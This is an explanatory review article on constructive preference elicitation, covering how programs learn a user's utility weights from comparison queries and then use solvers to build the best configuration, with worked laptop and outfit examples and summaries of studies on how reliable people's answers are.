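# Constructive preference elicitation: learning what a person wants from a few questions when the options are too many to list

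## Choosing when the options are too many to list

Constructive preference elicitation is a family of methods for learning what a person wants and then building an option to match, when there are too many options to list. It draws on decision theory, machine learning and mathematical optimisation. A program asks the user questions, usually which of two options she prefers, and estimates from her answers how much each property matters to her. An optimisation program then assembles the best option under that estimate. Researchers have tried the approach on personal computers, delivery routes, travel plans and furniture layouts.

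*Constructive Preference Elicitation* (Dragone, Teso and Passerini, 2018) opens with a tourist planning a trip through Italy. She must decide which cities to visit and in what order, how to travel between them, how long to stay and what to do in each place. Her budget and the length of her holiday rule out many plans but leave far more than she could look through. The decisions also depend on one another, since an extra night in Florence means one fewer in Rome. People in her position often fail to reach even a satisfactory choice, because the search is too large and keeping track of the dependencies overtaxes their memory and attention.

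One remedy would be to ask her for a list of requirements and search for a plan that meets them all. Planning agents built on language models commonly work this way, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, measured what such lists leave out. A traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 may gladly accept a rating of 3.3 if meals cost under 30 dollars, but a strict reading of her request excludes the cheaper restaurant. In 88 travel problems, each with a simulated traveller who would accept one such unstated trade-off, a fixed planning program delivered an acceptable plan 12% of the time from the original request and 55% of the time once the request included the trade-off. Showing the traveller concrete plans also recovered more of what she would accept than asking about her preferences in the abstract. The travellers were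 programs, but in a check with 20 human participants, a majority preferred the plan outside the request in every case where the trade-off was a real one. (Those participants judged on behalf of a described traveller, not for themselves.)

Requirements therefore work well for dates and destinations but poorly for anything a person would trade off against something else. For those wishes, the methods below use numbers that can offset one another.

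### Configurations, features and weights

A *configuration* is one complete option, such as a trip, a computer or a route, with a value for every component. *Hard constraints* are rules that a configuration must obey to be possible, such as a budget or a limit on which processors fit which machine. The *feasible set* contains all the configurations that obey these rules. The constraints define the set, so nobody has to list its members. *An Experience Report on the Optimization of the Product Configuration System* (Xu, Baarir and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example from the carmaker Renault. Two vehicle models and three fuels make six combinations, and a rule that the first model runs only on liquefied petroleum gas reduces them to four.

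What a seller can vary and what a buyer cares about are often different things. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues illustrate this with a computer in *A Constraint-Based Approach to Preference Elicitation and Decision Making*, an early statement of the problem. The processor and the memory are components. How well the machine handles desktop publishing is a property of the whole computer. A set of rules computes this property from the components, and the user can judge it without knowing one processor from another. Such properties are called the *features* of a configuration. Some features correspond to a single component, such as a car's color, while others, such as price or fuel consumption, depend on several.

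Each feature has a *weight*, an unknown number for how much it matters to this user. The *utility* of a configuration is a number for how good it is for her, and the usual assumption is that it equals the weighted sum of the features. If y is a configuration, φ₁(y) to φₙ(y) are its n features and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, then

u(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + … + wₙφₙ(y).

The sum lets a strength on one feature make up for a weakness on another, which a list of cut-offs cannot do. It is a simplification, because a component may be worth more when combined with another, and such interactions need features of their own. One reason to accept this simplification is that optimisation software often cannot maximise more complicated functions, even though programs can learn them, as *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) points out in its review of earlier work.

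A laptop with optional extras shows the parts together. The extras are large memory (M), a bright screen (S) and a light body (L), and the laptop may have at most two of them. Each extra is a component with the values yes and no, and also a feature with the values 1 and 0. The user's true weights are 5 for M, 3 for S and 4 for L. She would like all three best of all, at a utility of 12, but the constraint forbids it. Seven configurations remain:

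| Extras | True utility | Regret | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and L | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| M and S | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| S and L | 7 | 2 | 22% |
| M only | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| L only | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| S only | 3 | 6 | 67% |
| none | 0 | 9 | 100% |

The *recommendation* is the configuration the program proposes. Its *regret* is how much true utility the user loses by taking it instead of the best feasible configuration. *Relative regret* divides this loss by the true utility of the best configuration. A program that recommends MS therefore has a regret of 9 − 8 = 1 and a relative regret of one ninth. In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) count the queries a method needs to bring average relative regret below 10%, a level that earlier work had treated as acceptable.

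This loss can't be computed for a real person, because their true weights are unknown. Experimenters therefore use *simulated users*, programs with known weights that answer the questions and occasionally make mistakes. Low regret in simulation is good evidence that a method learns weights efficiently, but weaker evidence that it would satisfy a customer, because people, unlike simulated users, form some of their preferences while looking at the options.

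### Why a list will not do

With seven laptops, the user could look at the table. But each added component multiplies the number of configurations, while only adding to the number of weights. Teso, Passerini and Viappiani (2016), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning*, built test problems that isolate this effect. With r components and r possible values for each, there are r^r configurations. Giving every value of every component its own yes-or-no feature takes only r² weights. For r = 4, that is 256 configurations and 16 weights. For r = 10, it would be ten billion configurations and 100 weights.

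Realistic problems have the same structure. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) models the choice of a house and of a rental car, and assigns utilities to small groups of features. The configuration counts for both problems include combinations that the hard constraints rule out.

| Problem | Components | Configurations | Numbers that describe the preferences |
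|---|---|---|---|
| Test problem, r = 3 | 3 | 27 | 9 |
| Test problem, r = 4 | 4 | 256 | 16 |
| House purchase | 20 | 47,775,744 | 160 |
| Car rental | 26 | 61,917,360,000 | 435 |

A list of options becomes too long for a person well before it becomes too long for a computer. A user who ranked just 256 configurations by comparing every pair would have to make 32,640 comparisons. The personal-computer problem on which Teso and colleagues tested their method has 710,400 combinations of parts, and 16 compatibility rules exclude some of them. Defresne and colleagues enumerated all the feasible machines in their version of the problem, about 60,000, in roughly ten seconds. That list is too long for a customer but short enough for software, which matters when interpreting results on this benchmark. Some Renault vehicle ranges, by contrast, reach 10³² configurations, according to Xu and colleagues.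 A computer checking a billion of them every second would need more than two hundred thousand times the age of the universe to finish.

How much a program has to learn depends on the weights, not on the length of the list. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which applies the same model of hidden weights to transplant policy, shows that estimating d weights to within an error of ε takes at least on the order of d × log(1/ε) pairwise comparisons. Each answer can at best halve the candidates, so k answers can distinguish at most 2^k of them. The number of weight settings that differ noticeably at precision ε grows roughly like (1/ε)^d, and k must be large enough to distinguish them. Twice as many weights thus need about twice as many questions, while greater precision requires relatively few more.

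Learning the weights accurately takes that many questions, but making a good recommendation often takes fewer. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues observed that in many if not most cases, very partial information about a user's utility is enough for an optimal or nearly optimal decision. Preferences among impossible configurations don't directly affect the choice, and neither do fine distinctions among configurations that are certain to be worse than some other one. In the laptop example, if the user wants every extra at least a little and wants the screen least, ML is the best choice whatever the exact weights.

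### The elicitation loop

A *query* is one question put to the user. The simplest kind shows two configurations and asks for the better one, though a query may also offer more options or invite a different sort of answer. Nearly all the methods arrange their queries in the same loop:

1. Start with an estimate of the weights, which may be little more than a guess.
2. Choose a query, normally with the help of the current estimate.
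3. Receive the user's answer.
4. Update the estimate so that it agrees better with the answers so far.
5. Find the feasible configuration with the highest estimated utility and recommend it.
6. Stop if the user is satisfied or the agreed number of questions has run out, and otherwise return to step 2.

*Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces* (Dragone, Teso and Passerini, 2017) states the usual assumption that the user has a fixed true utility function, which the algorithm never observes. All the evidence about it comes from the user's answers. People make mistakes, so a usable method has to tolerate a few answers that contradict the rest.

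In the laptop example, suppose the program starts with weights of 4 for M, 4 for S and 3 for L. Under this estimate the best laptop is MS, with a utility of 8, and recommending it would leave the user with a regret of 1. The program shows her MS and ML. She picks ML, which has a utility of 9 under her true weights, compared with 8 for MS. A simple update rule, one of those in *Constructive Preference Elicitation*, adds the features of the chosen option to the weights and subtracts those of the rejected one. M stays at 4 because both laptops have it, while L rises to 4 and S falls to 3. ML is now the best laptop under the estimate, and regret drops to zero. The weight of M is still 4 instead of 5, but the recommendation is right anyway. If she had picked MS by mistake, the rule would have moved S to 5 and L to 2, and the program would have kept recommending MS until later answers corrected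 the weights.

Step 5 is where the word "constructive" comes in. When the options form a catalogue, a program can score each item and pick the highest. Here it has no items to score. It hands the estimated weights and the hard constraints to a *solver*, a program that finds the best configuration under given constraints and a given objective. For the laptop with its true weights, the solver's task is to choose x_M, x_S and x_L, each either 0 or 1, so as to

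maximise 5x_M + 3x_S + 4x_L, subject to x_M + x_S + x_L ≤ 2.

This is a small *mixed-integer linear program*, meaning that the objective and constraints are linear and some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. Logical rules can also be written as linear constraints. For example, "at least one of A and B" becomes x_A + x_B ≥ 1.

Solvers avoid the list by discarding many configurations at a time. In branch and bound, a common technique, the solver fixes some components and computes the most that any configuration with those choices could be worth. Once it has found ML, worth 9, it can drop every laptop without large memory at once, since the other two extras together add only 7. These problems are NP-hard, and some instances are too hard for every known method, but Dragone's *Constructive Recommendation* reports that existing solvers quickly handle problems with hundreds of variables.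 The resulting configuration may be one that no seller has assembled and that the user did not see in any query.

Learned weights can also be reused on new problems. A delivery company balances distance against fuel in much the same way from one day to the next. Defresne and colleagues learned the weights on 50 routing problems, then used them to build routes for ten new ones, given each new problem's constraints and distances, without asking further questions.

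### Three neighbouring tasks

Collaborative filtering, familiar from film and book recommendations, offers a user what people with similar preferences found relevant (*An Overview of Recommender Systems and Machine Learning in Feature Modeling*, 2021). It is hard to apply when the options are too many to list, because two users will rarely choose the same configuration, which leaves little overlap between their histories.

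In active learning, which *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reviews, a program chooses which unlabelled examples a human annotator should label. Elicitation also involves choosing which questions to ask, and Defresne and colleagues borrow directly from active learning. Unlike active learning, which aims for an accurate model, elicitation collects preferences rather than labels and needs accuracy only where it changes the recommendation. The most uncertain examples can also be nearly identical or uninteresting, which makes them hard for an ordinary customer to judge.

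Product configurators also aim to find a good configuration, but they typically do not learn the customer's preferences. Renault's online system lets a customer choose a model, an engine or another option and shows the matching vehicles within a second. It does not estimate which of these she would like. A configurator can, however, collect data on its users' choices and use them to predict individual preferences.

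## Writing down preferences with few numbers

Twenty yes-or-no components make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. If the user's opinion of one configuration gave no information about her opinion of any other, finding the best one would take 1,048,575 comparisons, because every other configuration has to lose at least one comparison.

Suppose instead that each component adds a fixed amount to her utility, whatever the other 19 are. The program then has only 20 weights to learn. If she prefers some configuration with a component to the same configuration without it, she has the same preference in all 524,288 settings of the other components. Twenty such questions would find the best configuration if there were no hard constraints. Constraints may force her to give up one component to get another, so the program also needs to know which weights are larger.

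A few questions can therefore be enough only if preferences have structure. Researchers have proposed several kinds of structure, and each depends on an assumption about the user that may be false.

### Additive utility

The simplest structure is *additive utility*, in which every component makes its own separate contribution:

u(y) = u₁(y₁) + u₂(y₂) + … + u_N(y_N).

Here y₁ to y_N are the values of the N components, and each *subutility*, such as u₁, assigns a number to every value its component can take. A yes-or-no component needs only one number, the gain from having it. Additive utility is the special case of the weighted sum of features where each feature depends on a single component.

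The formula is practical because a program can ask about one component at a time. People have difficulty considering more than five or six at once, according to research cited in *Minimax Regret Based Elicitation of Generalized Additive Utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007). The paper also states that the formula holds only if the user is indifferent between any two lotteries over configurations in which each value of each component has the same probability in both, however the lotteries combine those values.

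A person who wants her jacket and trousers to match fails this test. Suppose one coin toss gives her either an all-black or an all-white outfit, and another gives her either a black jacket with white trousers or a white jacket with black trousers. Each garment is black half the time in both tosses, but she prefers the first toss.

No additive utility fits her, and the proof takes two lines. Write j for the subutility of the jacket and t for that of the trousers. She prefers a black jacket with black trousers and a white jacket with white trousers, so

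j(black) + t(black) > j(white) + t(black), which gives j(black) > j(white);

j(white) + t(white) > j(black) + t(white), which gives j(white) > j(black).

The two conclusions contradict each other. More questions won't help, and a program that assumes additive utility will have to treat one of her two honest answers as a mistake.

### Utility over groups of components

*Generalised additive independence*, usually shortened to GAI, allows components to interact within groups. The utility has one term for each group A, B, C and so on:

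u(y) = u_A(y_A) + u_B(y_B) + u_C(y_C) + …,

where y_A is the part of the configuration that lies in group A. The groups may overlap. The condition on lotteries becomes weaker, since the user need only be indifferent when two lotteries give every combination of values within each group the same probability.

For the outfit, it is enough to group the jacket and trousers and assign a subutility of 1 to the two matching pairs and 0 to the other two. This amounts to adding a feature, "jacket and trousers match", to the weighted sum. The utility is still linear in its weights, so methods that learn weights still apply.

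*Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024) gives an example with overlapping groups of attributes. A buyer wants a Ferrari in red but a Porsche in blue, and black seats in a red car but white seats in a blue one. One table of subutilities covers make and body colour, and another covers body colour and seat colour. With three makes, three body colours and two seat colours, the tables have 9 + 6 = 15 entries. An additive utility would need 8 entries, and listing every car would need 18.

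The saving is small here but grows with the number of components, provided the groups stay small. A group of three yes-or-no components already needs a table of eight entries, and each further member doubles it. For 20 yes-or-no components, the number of weights depends on which interactions the model allows:

| Interactions allowed | Weights |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Every pair | 210 |
| Every pair and triple | 1,350 |
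| Groups of any size | 1,048,575 |

Overlap also makes the entries ambiguous. If we add 5 to every red entry in the make-and-body table and subtract 5 from every red entry in the body-and-seat table, each car's total stays the same, but a red Porsche may now rank above a blue one in the first table. Braziunas and Boutilier therefore warn that eliciting each table on its own can badly misrepresent the user. In their method, questions about one group hold fixed any component outside it that shares another group with one of its members. A few questions about complete configurations then put all the tables on a common scale.

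### Conditional preference networks

Some people find it easier to state rules than to supply anything that leads to numbers. A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, records rules of the form "if the jacket is black, I prefer black trousers, all else being equal". Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, give each component a table that ranks its values, and the ranking may depend on the values of other components, called its parents. Suppose a customer wants a black jacket, then trousers to match the jacket, then shoes to match the trousers:

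| Component | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket | none | black over white |
| Trousers | black jacket | black over white |
| Trousers | white jacket | white over black |
| Shoes | black trousers | black over white |
| Shoes | white trousers | white over black |

A complete network orders any two configurations that differ in one component. Configurations that differ in more components are compared by chaining such steps. Without constraints, the best configuration is easy to find. In this example, we give the jacket its preferred value, then do the same for the components that depend on it, which results in an all-black outfit.

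The eight outfits form 28 pairs, and these rules order all but one: an all-white outfit and one with a black jacket, white trousers and black shoes. The first breaks only the jacket rule, while the second breaks the trouser and shoe rules. A rule higher up the network takes priority over any single rule below it, but the tables don't specify whether it outweighs two. If hard constraints left only these two outfits, the network could not recommend one, whereas a utility could, because its weights record how much each thing matters. In larger networks, even determining whether the rules order two given configurations is NP-hard in general.

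Black is the better jacket colour whatever goes with it, and parents take priority, so the rules also rank a black jacket with white trousers and white shoes above the all-white outfit. This suits a customer who cares most about the jacket, but not one who only wants the colours to match. Boutilier and colleagues show that declaring the second customer indifferent between jacket colours makes the network contradict itself. They suggest merging the two garments into one component, much as GAI does, or letting each garment depend on the other, which makes consistency harder to check.

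Incomplete tables are a more serious difficulty for elicitation, because any table may have gaps until the last question. Without the rule for trousers under a white jacket, the network gives no basis for choosing between two white-jacket outfits that differ only in their trousers. *Constructive Preference Elicitation* is slightly too pessimistic in concluding that configurations in such gaps cannot be compared even approximately, and that filling all the gaps is infeasible beyond about a dozen components. Boutilier and colleagues extend their search to incomplete tables, where it returns every configuration that no other is known to beat. But before the first question all the tables are empty, so the search returns every configuration. A utility estimate, by contrast, always gives some recommendation, and it can improve with each answer.

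### When most weights are near zero

Even 20 weights may be more than a program needs to learn. A car buyer may care a lot about fuel consumption and trunk size and hardly at all about top speed or wheel covers. *Constructive Preference Elicitation* describes this pattern as typical when there are many components. Preferences are *sparse* if most of the weights are zero or close to it.

Counting possibilities shows how much this could save. Suppose each of 20 weights takes one of 16 levels. That makes 2⁸⁰ combinations, which take at least 80 yes-or-no answers to tell apart. If 17 of the weights are zero and only three take one of the 16 levels, there are 1,140 ways to choose the three and about 4.7 million combinations in all. The minimum falls to 23 answers, even though the program does not know in advance which three matter. (Real questions rarely split the possibilities so evenly, so both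 figures are optimistic.)

Sparsity assumes that a person cares about only a few features, which will suit a casual buyer better than an expert with opinions on every part. Some methods build this assumption into the learning step, as SetMargin does by penalizing non-zero weights. This is risky because a feature with a small weight early on can become important once the user has seen what is available.

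### Does structure make elicitation cheap?

The argument for relying on structure has three premises:

1. The program has a feature for everything the user cares about.
2. The features contribute independently, or interact only within small groups that the program knows.
3. A weighted sum of these features represents her preferences closely enough.

If all three assumptions hold, a few dozen weights determine the utility of every configuration, and each answer gives information about configurations she has never seen. But there are objections to each assumption.

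Features can be missing because the designer left them out or because the user has not thought of them yet. If a user dislikes fan noise and no feature measures it, she may prefer one of two laptops whose listed features are identical, and no choice of weights can explain that preference. Since people form some of their preferences while browsing, even a careful initial list may be incomplete.

Independence fails for the matching outfit, and fixing this requires knowing which components interact. According to Herin and colleagues, most earlier work on GAI either took the groups as given or allowed only very small ones. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) instead derives the groups from the answers. Of the models that can reproduce the answers, it looks for those whose largest group is as small as possible, then for those among them with the fewest terms. The two answers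 about jackets would rule out every additive model and lead to a model with a pair of interacting components. But a mistaken answer can also rule out the additive models, and so add an interaction that isn't there.

A weighted sum may also be too simple to represent a user's preferences, even with added terms for small groups of criteria. Suppose a user wants a balance between two criteria, each scored from 0 to 1, and prefers the scores (0.5, 0.5) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). A weighted sum gives the balanced option the average of the other two utilities, so it can't rank that option above both. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2023), in *Learning Preference Models with Sparse Interactions of Criteria*, point out that a bonus proportional to the lower score solves the problem. With 20 criteria, however, a bonus for doing well on all of them is a single interaction among all 20, so a model limited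 to pairs or triples can't include it. Without that limit, there are more than a million possible interactions to choose from.

Their method allows all of these interactions but penalises each one it uses, so it keeps only a few. They trained it on 500 simulated comparisons and measured how often it put a new pair of options in the wrong order. With 16 criteria, it erred on 6% of pairs. A model limited to interactions between two criteria erred on 22%, and one that also allowed interactions among three erred on 49%, about the same as guessing. The last model has 696 coefficients, more than the number of training comparisons, which probably explains why allowing more interactions made it worse. The simulated preferences were themselves sparse, so the test favoured their method.

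Results on ratings of real items are more mixed. Herin and colleagues (2024) compared models on several public datasets, training each model on 80% of the ratings and testing it on the rest. The table gives the average error for the four datasets that contain human judgements or overall quality scores. Items in these datasets are described by four or five attributes.

| Items rated | Ratings | Weighted sum | Additive | Pairs | Groups of any size |
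|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates, psychological assessment | 488 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Cities | 216 | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Lecturers | 1,000 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.171 | 0.124 |
| Job candidates, acceptance or rejection | 1,000 | 0.243 | 0.201 | 0.118 | 0.047 |

A weighted sum does as well as any other model on the first dataset. For the cities, letting the value of an attribute rise unevenly, as additive utility permits, improves the fit, but modeling interactions between attributes does not. On the last two datasets, ignoring interactions roughly doubles or quadruples the error. Nobody can tell in advance which of these cases a new user will resemble.

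These methods also learned from hundreds of examples, far more than one person would supply in a sitting. With 20 answers, a simple model that is slightly wrong may well recommend better configurations than a flexible one that the answers barely constrain. *Online Learning of Capacity-Based Preference Models*, by the same researchers, fits interactions as examples arrive, which is closer to how elicitation works.

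Solvers often can't maximise anything more complicated than a weighted sum. That is a reason to use weighted sums, but not evidence that people's preferences have that form. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* cites psychological research on decision making in support of linear models.

Many interactions can also be written exactly in linear form, so requiring linearity excludes less than it seems to. Let J and T be 1 for a black jacket and black trousers and 0 for white ones, and let s, between 0 and 1, represent whether they match. The constraints s ≤ 1 − J + T and s ≤ 1 + J − T force s to 0 when the colours differ and allow it to reach 1 when they agree. If matching has a positive weight, the solver sets s as high as the constraints allow. The bonus for balance works the same way, with a variable that may not exceed either score. Each interaction adds variables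 and constraints, so using few interactions makes the problem easier to solve, as well as reducing what the user has to answer.

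## What can be asked and what an answer reveals

If a weighted sum of features represents a user's preferences, every answer she gives is evidence about the weights. Some questions narrow the weights down more than others, and some are much harder to answer. The table uses the laptop example to show most of the kinds of question, with true weights of 5 for large memory (M), 3 for a bright screen (S) and 4 for a light body (L). The weights the program is trying to learn are w_M, w_S and w_L, and the user makes no mistakes.

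| Query | Example | Answer | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How many points is MS worth? | 8 | w_M + w_S = 8 |
| Bound | Is MS worth at least 7 points? | yes | w_M + w_S ≥ 7 |
| Standard gamble | MS for certain, or an 80% chance of ML and otherwise no extras? | MS | w_M + w_S ≥ 0.8(w_M + w_L) |
| Comparison | ML or MS? | ML | w_L ≥ w_S |
| Choice from a set | Which is best: ML, MS or SL? | ML | w_L ≥ w_S and w_M ≥ w_S |
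| Request to improve | Change MS into something you like better. | swaps S for L | w_L > w_S |
| Request for a reason | Why ML rather than MS? | "It's lighter." | w_L > 0 |

Auctioneers also ask a bidder what a bundle of goods is worth to her, or which bundle she would buy at given prices. A chat program can ask an open question, such as what the laptop is for.

### An answer as a cut through the possible weights

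If the user prefers ML to MS, then ML has at least as much utility:

w_M + w_L ≥ w_M + w_S.

Both laptops have the large memory, so w_M cancels, leaving w_L ≥ w_S. Before the question, her weights could lie anywhere in a square chart with w_S (the screen) along the bottom and w_L (the light body) up the side, both running from 0 to 10. Her answer rules out everything below the diagonal line w_L = w_S. Her true weights, w_S = 3 and w_L = 4, lie just above that line.

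The same happens with any number of features. If she prefers y to y′, then

w₁(φ₁(y) − φ₁(y′)) + … + w_n(φ_n(y) − φ_n(y′)) ≥ 0.

With three weights, the boundary between weights that favor one option and weights that favor the other is a plane. Features that are the same in both options don't affect it. Each further answer adds another boundary, and the weights consistent with all the answers form a region with flat sides.

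Suppose the program next shows her ML and SL, and she picks ML. Now w_M ≥ w_S as well, so the screen is the extra she wants least. If all weights between 0 and 10 were equally likely at the start, a third of the weight combinations remain possible. ML is the best laptop under all of them, so the program doesn't need to ask whether she cares more about memory or lightness.

A single choice from all three laptops would have produced both constraints. According to *Constructive Preference Elicitation*, picking the best of K options gives K − 1 constraints, one for each rejected option. The choice doesn't show how the person would rank the rejected options.

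An exact rating gives more information than a comparison because it provides an equation. Ratings of 9 for ML, 8 for MS and 7 for SL are enough to solve for all three weights. But if she mistakenly gives SL an 8, every weight shifts by half a point, to 4.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A bound query requires less precision because she only has to say whether the value is above or below a given number.

Comparisons don't show how strong a preference is. If a user prefers ML to MS, MS could still be nearly as good or a serious disappointment. A *standard gamble* measures the difference by comparing an option with a lottery between the best and worst configurations. In its classic form, the user names the probability at which she has no preference, which for MS would be 8/9. Braziunas and Boutilier use an easier version that fixes the probability and asks a yes-or-no question. If she prefers MS for certain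 to an 80% chance of ML, then MS is worth at least 80% of ML, and recommending MS instead would lose at most 20%. To answer, she has to weigh probabilities as well as laptops.

Asking the user to improve a proposal yields the same kind of constraint as a comparison, except that the user supplies the better option. She has to find a change that the hard constraints allow, which is easy when she can drag a table across a floor plan and harder when the parts of a computer must fit together. Asking for a reason reveals the sign of one weight but not its size. It can also reveal a feature missing from the program's model, such as fan noise, that could not be discovered through comparisons, however many the program asked for.

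### Allowing for mistakes

Treating answers as strict constraints is risky. If the user picks MS by mistake, the program discards every set of weights with w_L > w_S, including the true one, and no later answer can bring it back. A *response model* avoids this by giving each possible answer a probability. The usual one for pairs is the *Bradley–Terry model*, with which Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, simulated their users:

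P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(u(y) − u(y′)))).

The positive number α measures how reliably the user picks the better option. The true utilities of ML and MS differ by 1, so with α = 1 she picks the wrong one with probability 1 / (1 + e), or about 27% of the time. The error rate falls to 12% for a difference of 2 and to 0.7% for a difference of 5. When the utilities are equal, she picks at random.

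Under this model, an answer makes some weights more plausible and others less so, without excluding any. For example, the probability that she picks ML is 73% under her true weights and 27% under a wrong guess of 4 for M, 4 for S and 3 for L. If she picks ML, the odds of the true weights against the guess are multiplied by 2.7. A mistaken answer would divide those odds by 2.7, but later answers could reverse that.

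The error rate depends on the scale of the utilities. In one set-up, Guo and Sanner drew weights between 1 and 100 and kept α at 1. A utility difference of 10, which is small on that scale, would then produce a wrong answer about once in 22,000 questions. Their simulated users therefore made almost all their mistakes when two options were nearly tied, and real customers may be less reliable.

For a choice from a set, the *Plackett–Luce model* makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

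P(y from the set) = exp(αu(y)) / (sum of exp(αu(z)) over all options z in the set).

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. When the options are ML, MS and SL and α = 1, the user picks ML 67% of the time, MS 24% and SL 9%. The model treats a full ranking as a series of choices, first the best of three and then the better of the remaining two, so the user gives the correct order with probability 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49.

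The formula goes wrong when options are near-duplicates. If the program adds a second MS that differs only in colour, which she doesn't care about, the predicted share of ML drops from 67% to 53%. A real user would probably treat the two MS laptops as one option and choose ML about as often as before. This is one reason to keep the options in a query distinct.

Users may also want to answer "no preference". One way to allow this is to assume that a user has no preference when the two options' utilities differ by at most some threshold ε, which *Efficient pairwise preference elicitation allowing for indifference* (2017) treats as specific to each user. For ML and MS, this answer means that w_L and w_S are within ε of each other. On the chart, it leaves a band along the diagonal, which can be smaller than the half that a definite preference would leave.

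Guo and Sanner use such a threshold for learning, but their simulated users follow a smoother rule, where

P(no preference) = exp(−β|u(y) − u(y′)|),

and a user who does have a preference follows Bradley–Terry. With α = β = 1 and a utility difference of 1, she has no preference 37% of the time, picks the better option 46% of the time and picks the worse one 17% of the time. The mismatch was deliberate, since a real user won't follow the program's model exactly either.

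### How many answers it takes

Suppose a shop can build 700,000 different computers and any of them could be the user's favourite. Since q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities, 19 answers can distinguish only 524,288 computers. Finding the favourite therefore takes at least 20 answers in the worst case, however the program picks its questions.

Larger choice sets reduce the number of questions but hardly reduce the amount of reading. A choice from four options has four possible outcomes, so ten answers could provide as much information as 20 choices between pairs. The user would still look at 40 configurations in both cases.

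Actual methods need more questions than this minimum. *Constructive Preference Elicitation* reports that SetMargin, which builds its own choice queries, needed 50 to 70 of them on average to find a computer within 10% of the best among more than 700,000.

On the other hand, a good recommendation may need fewer than 20 answers, because many configurations cannot be anyone's favourite. Of the seven laptops, only ML, MS and SL can be best for a user who wants every extra. Two comparisons were enough to choose among these, while choosing among all seven could take three yes-or-no answers. The user may also be content with something close to the best. If 700 well-chosen computers included a nearly optimal one for every possible user, ten answers could be enough to pick the right one.

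Mistakes push the number up. Information theory measures an answer in bits, where one bit is what a reliable yes-or-no answer gives when both outcomes are equally likely. If each answer is wrong with probability e, it gives at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. Finding one computer among 700,000 takes 19.4 bits. At an error rate of 10%, an answer is worth at most 0.53 bits, so near-certainty requires about 37 answers. At 27%, an answer is worth 0.16 bits and the figure rises to about 120.

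Asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer would lower the error rate only from 27% to 18%, and only if the mistakes were independent. A person who misread a laptop's description once may well misread it again. Asking different questions about the same weights is usually a better use of her patience.

### What people find easy and answer consistently

Comparisons are popular partly because people are more confident about which option they prefer than about how much they prefer it. Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*. In their study, 220 people in Germany valued states of health in an online survey and took it again about two weeks later. When asked whether the worst state in the survey was better or worse than being dead, 83% gave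 the same answer both times.

The participants' numbers were much less stable. When they placed the state they had preferred on a numerical scale, agreement between the two surveys was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. Only 42% ranked the same aspect of health as most important both times. Group averages barely changed, but that is little help to a program that serves one person. Ratings were far more stable in some earlier studies that Moolla and colleagues review, with agreement between 0.78 and 0.94, so the survey's design may partly explain the low agreement.

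Standard gambles can also give fairly stable values. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 21 people in Lebanon used them to value health states in two interviews three to four weeks apart, and agreement between the interviews was 0.67. However, six of the people reversed the order of the two worst states in their rankings.

Comparisons are not always reliable either. *Experience and rationality under risk* repeated choices between options that each participant had found almost equally good, and participants gave the same answer 70.8% of the time. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, where participants chose between two services or neither, only 57.9% of repeated answers matched.

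These percentages measure how often users repeat an answer, not how often they answer correctly. A user who errs independently 27% of the time gives the same answer twice only 61% of the time, because her answers match only when both are right or both are wrong. By the same reasoning, agreement of 70.8% corresponds to an error rate of about 18%. Remembering the first answer can raise agreement without improving accuracy, while a real change of mind lowers it.

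As a program learns what a user wants, it tends to compare options that are all good for her and increasingly close in true utility. Her later answers may therefore be less reliable than her early ones, although a wrong choice between two nearly equal options also does her less harm.

The amount a person must take in at once to answer a question also matters. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, had 32 people try eight ways of stating preferences about holidays. Ranking 27 complete holidays was the least liked method and took the most effort. Rating or ranking single properties, such as the location, took little effort and was fairly popular.

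Another method let participants move from one holiday to another by changing one property at a time. They found this harder than ordering properties, but it revealed that for 34% of them, the most and least preferred holidays shared at least one property value, which the simpler methods had missed. Such an overlap is impossible if utility is additive and a person has a definite preference on every property, because the best holiday then has the best value of each property and the worst holiday has the worst. Some of these people may have been indifferent to the shared property, but others probably had preferences that depended on the rest of the holiday.

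Users may dislike a question format even when it is simple. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a study in which users were less willing to accept a decision aid that made them compare the importance of two attributes directly, since this took more effort and made them feel more conflicted. *Choice-Based Preference Elicitation to Reduce the Cold Start Problem* (Fink, 2025) also found drawbacks to comparisons when it tested picture-based questions about leisure activities with 382 people. Choosing between two activities had the lowest completion rate, and picking the best and worst of four took the longest. Swiping to like or dislike was the easiest method and had the highest completion rate, but it gave the least accurate profiles. Star ratings gave the most accurate ones.

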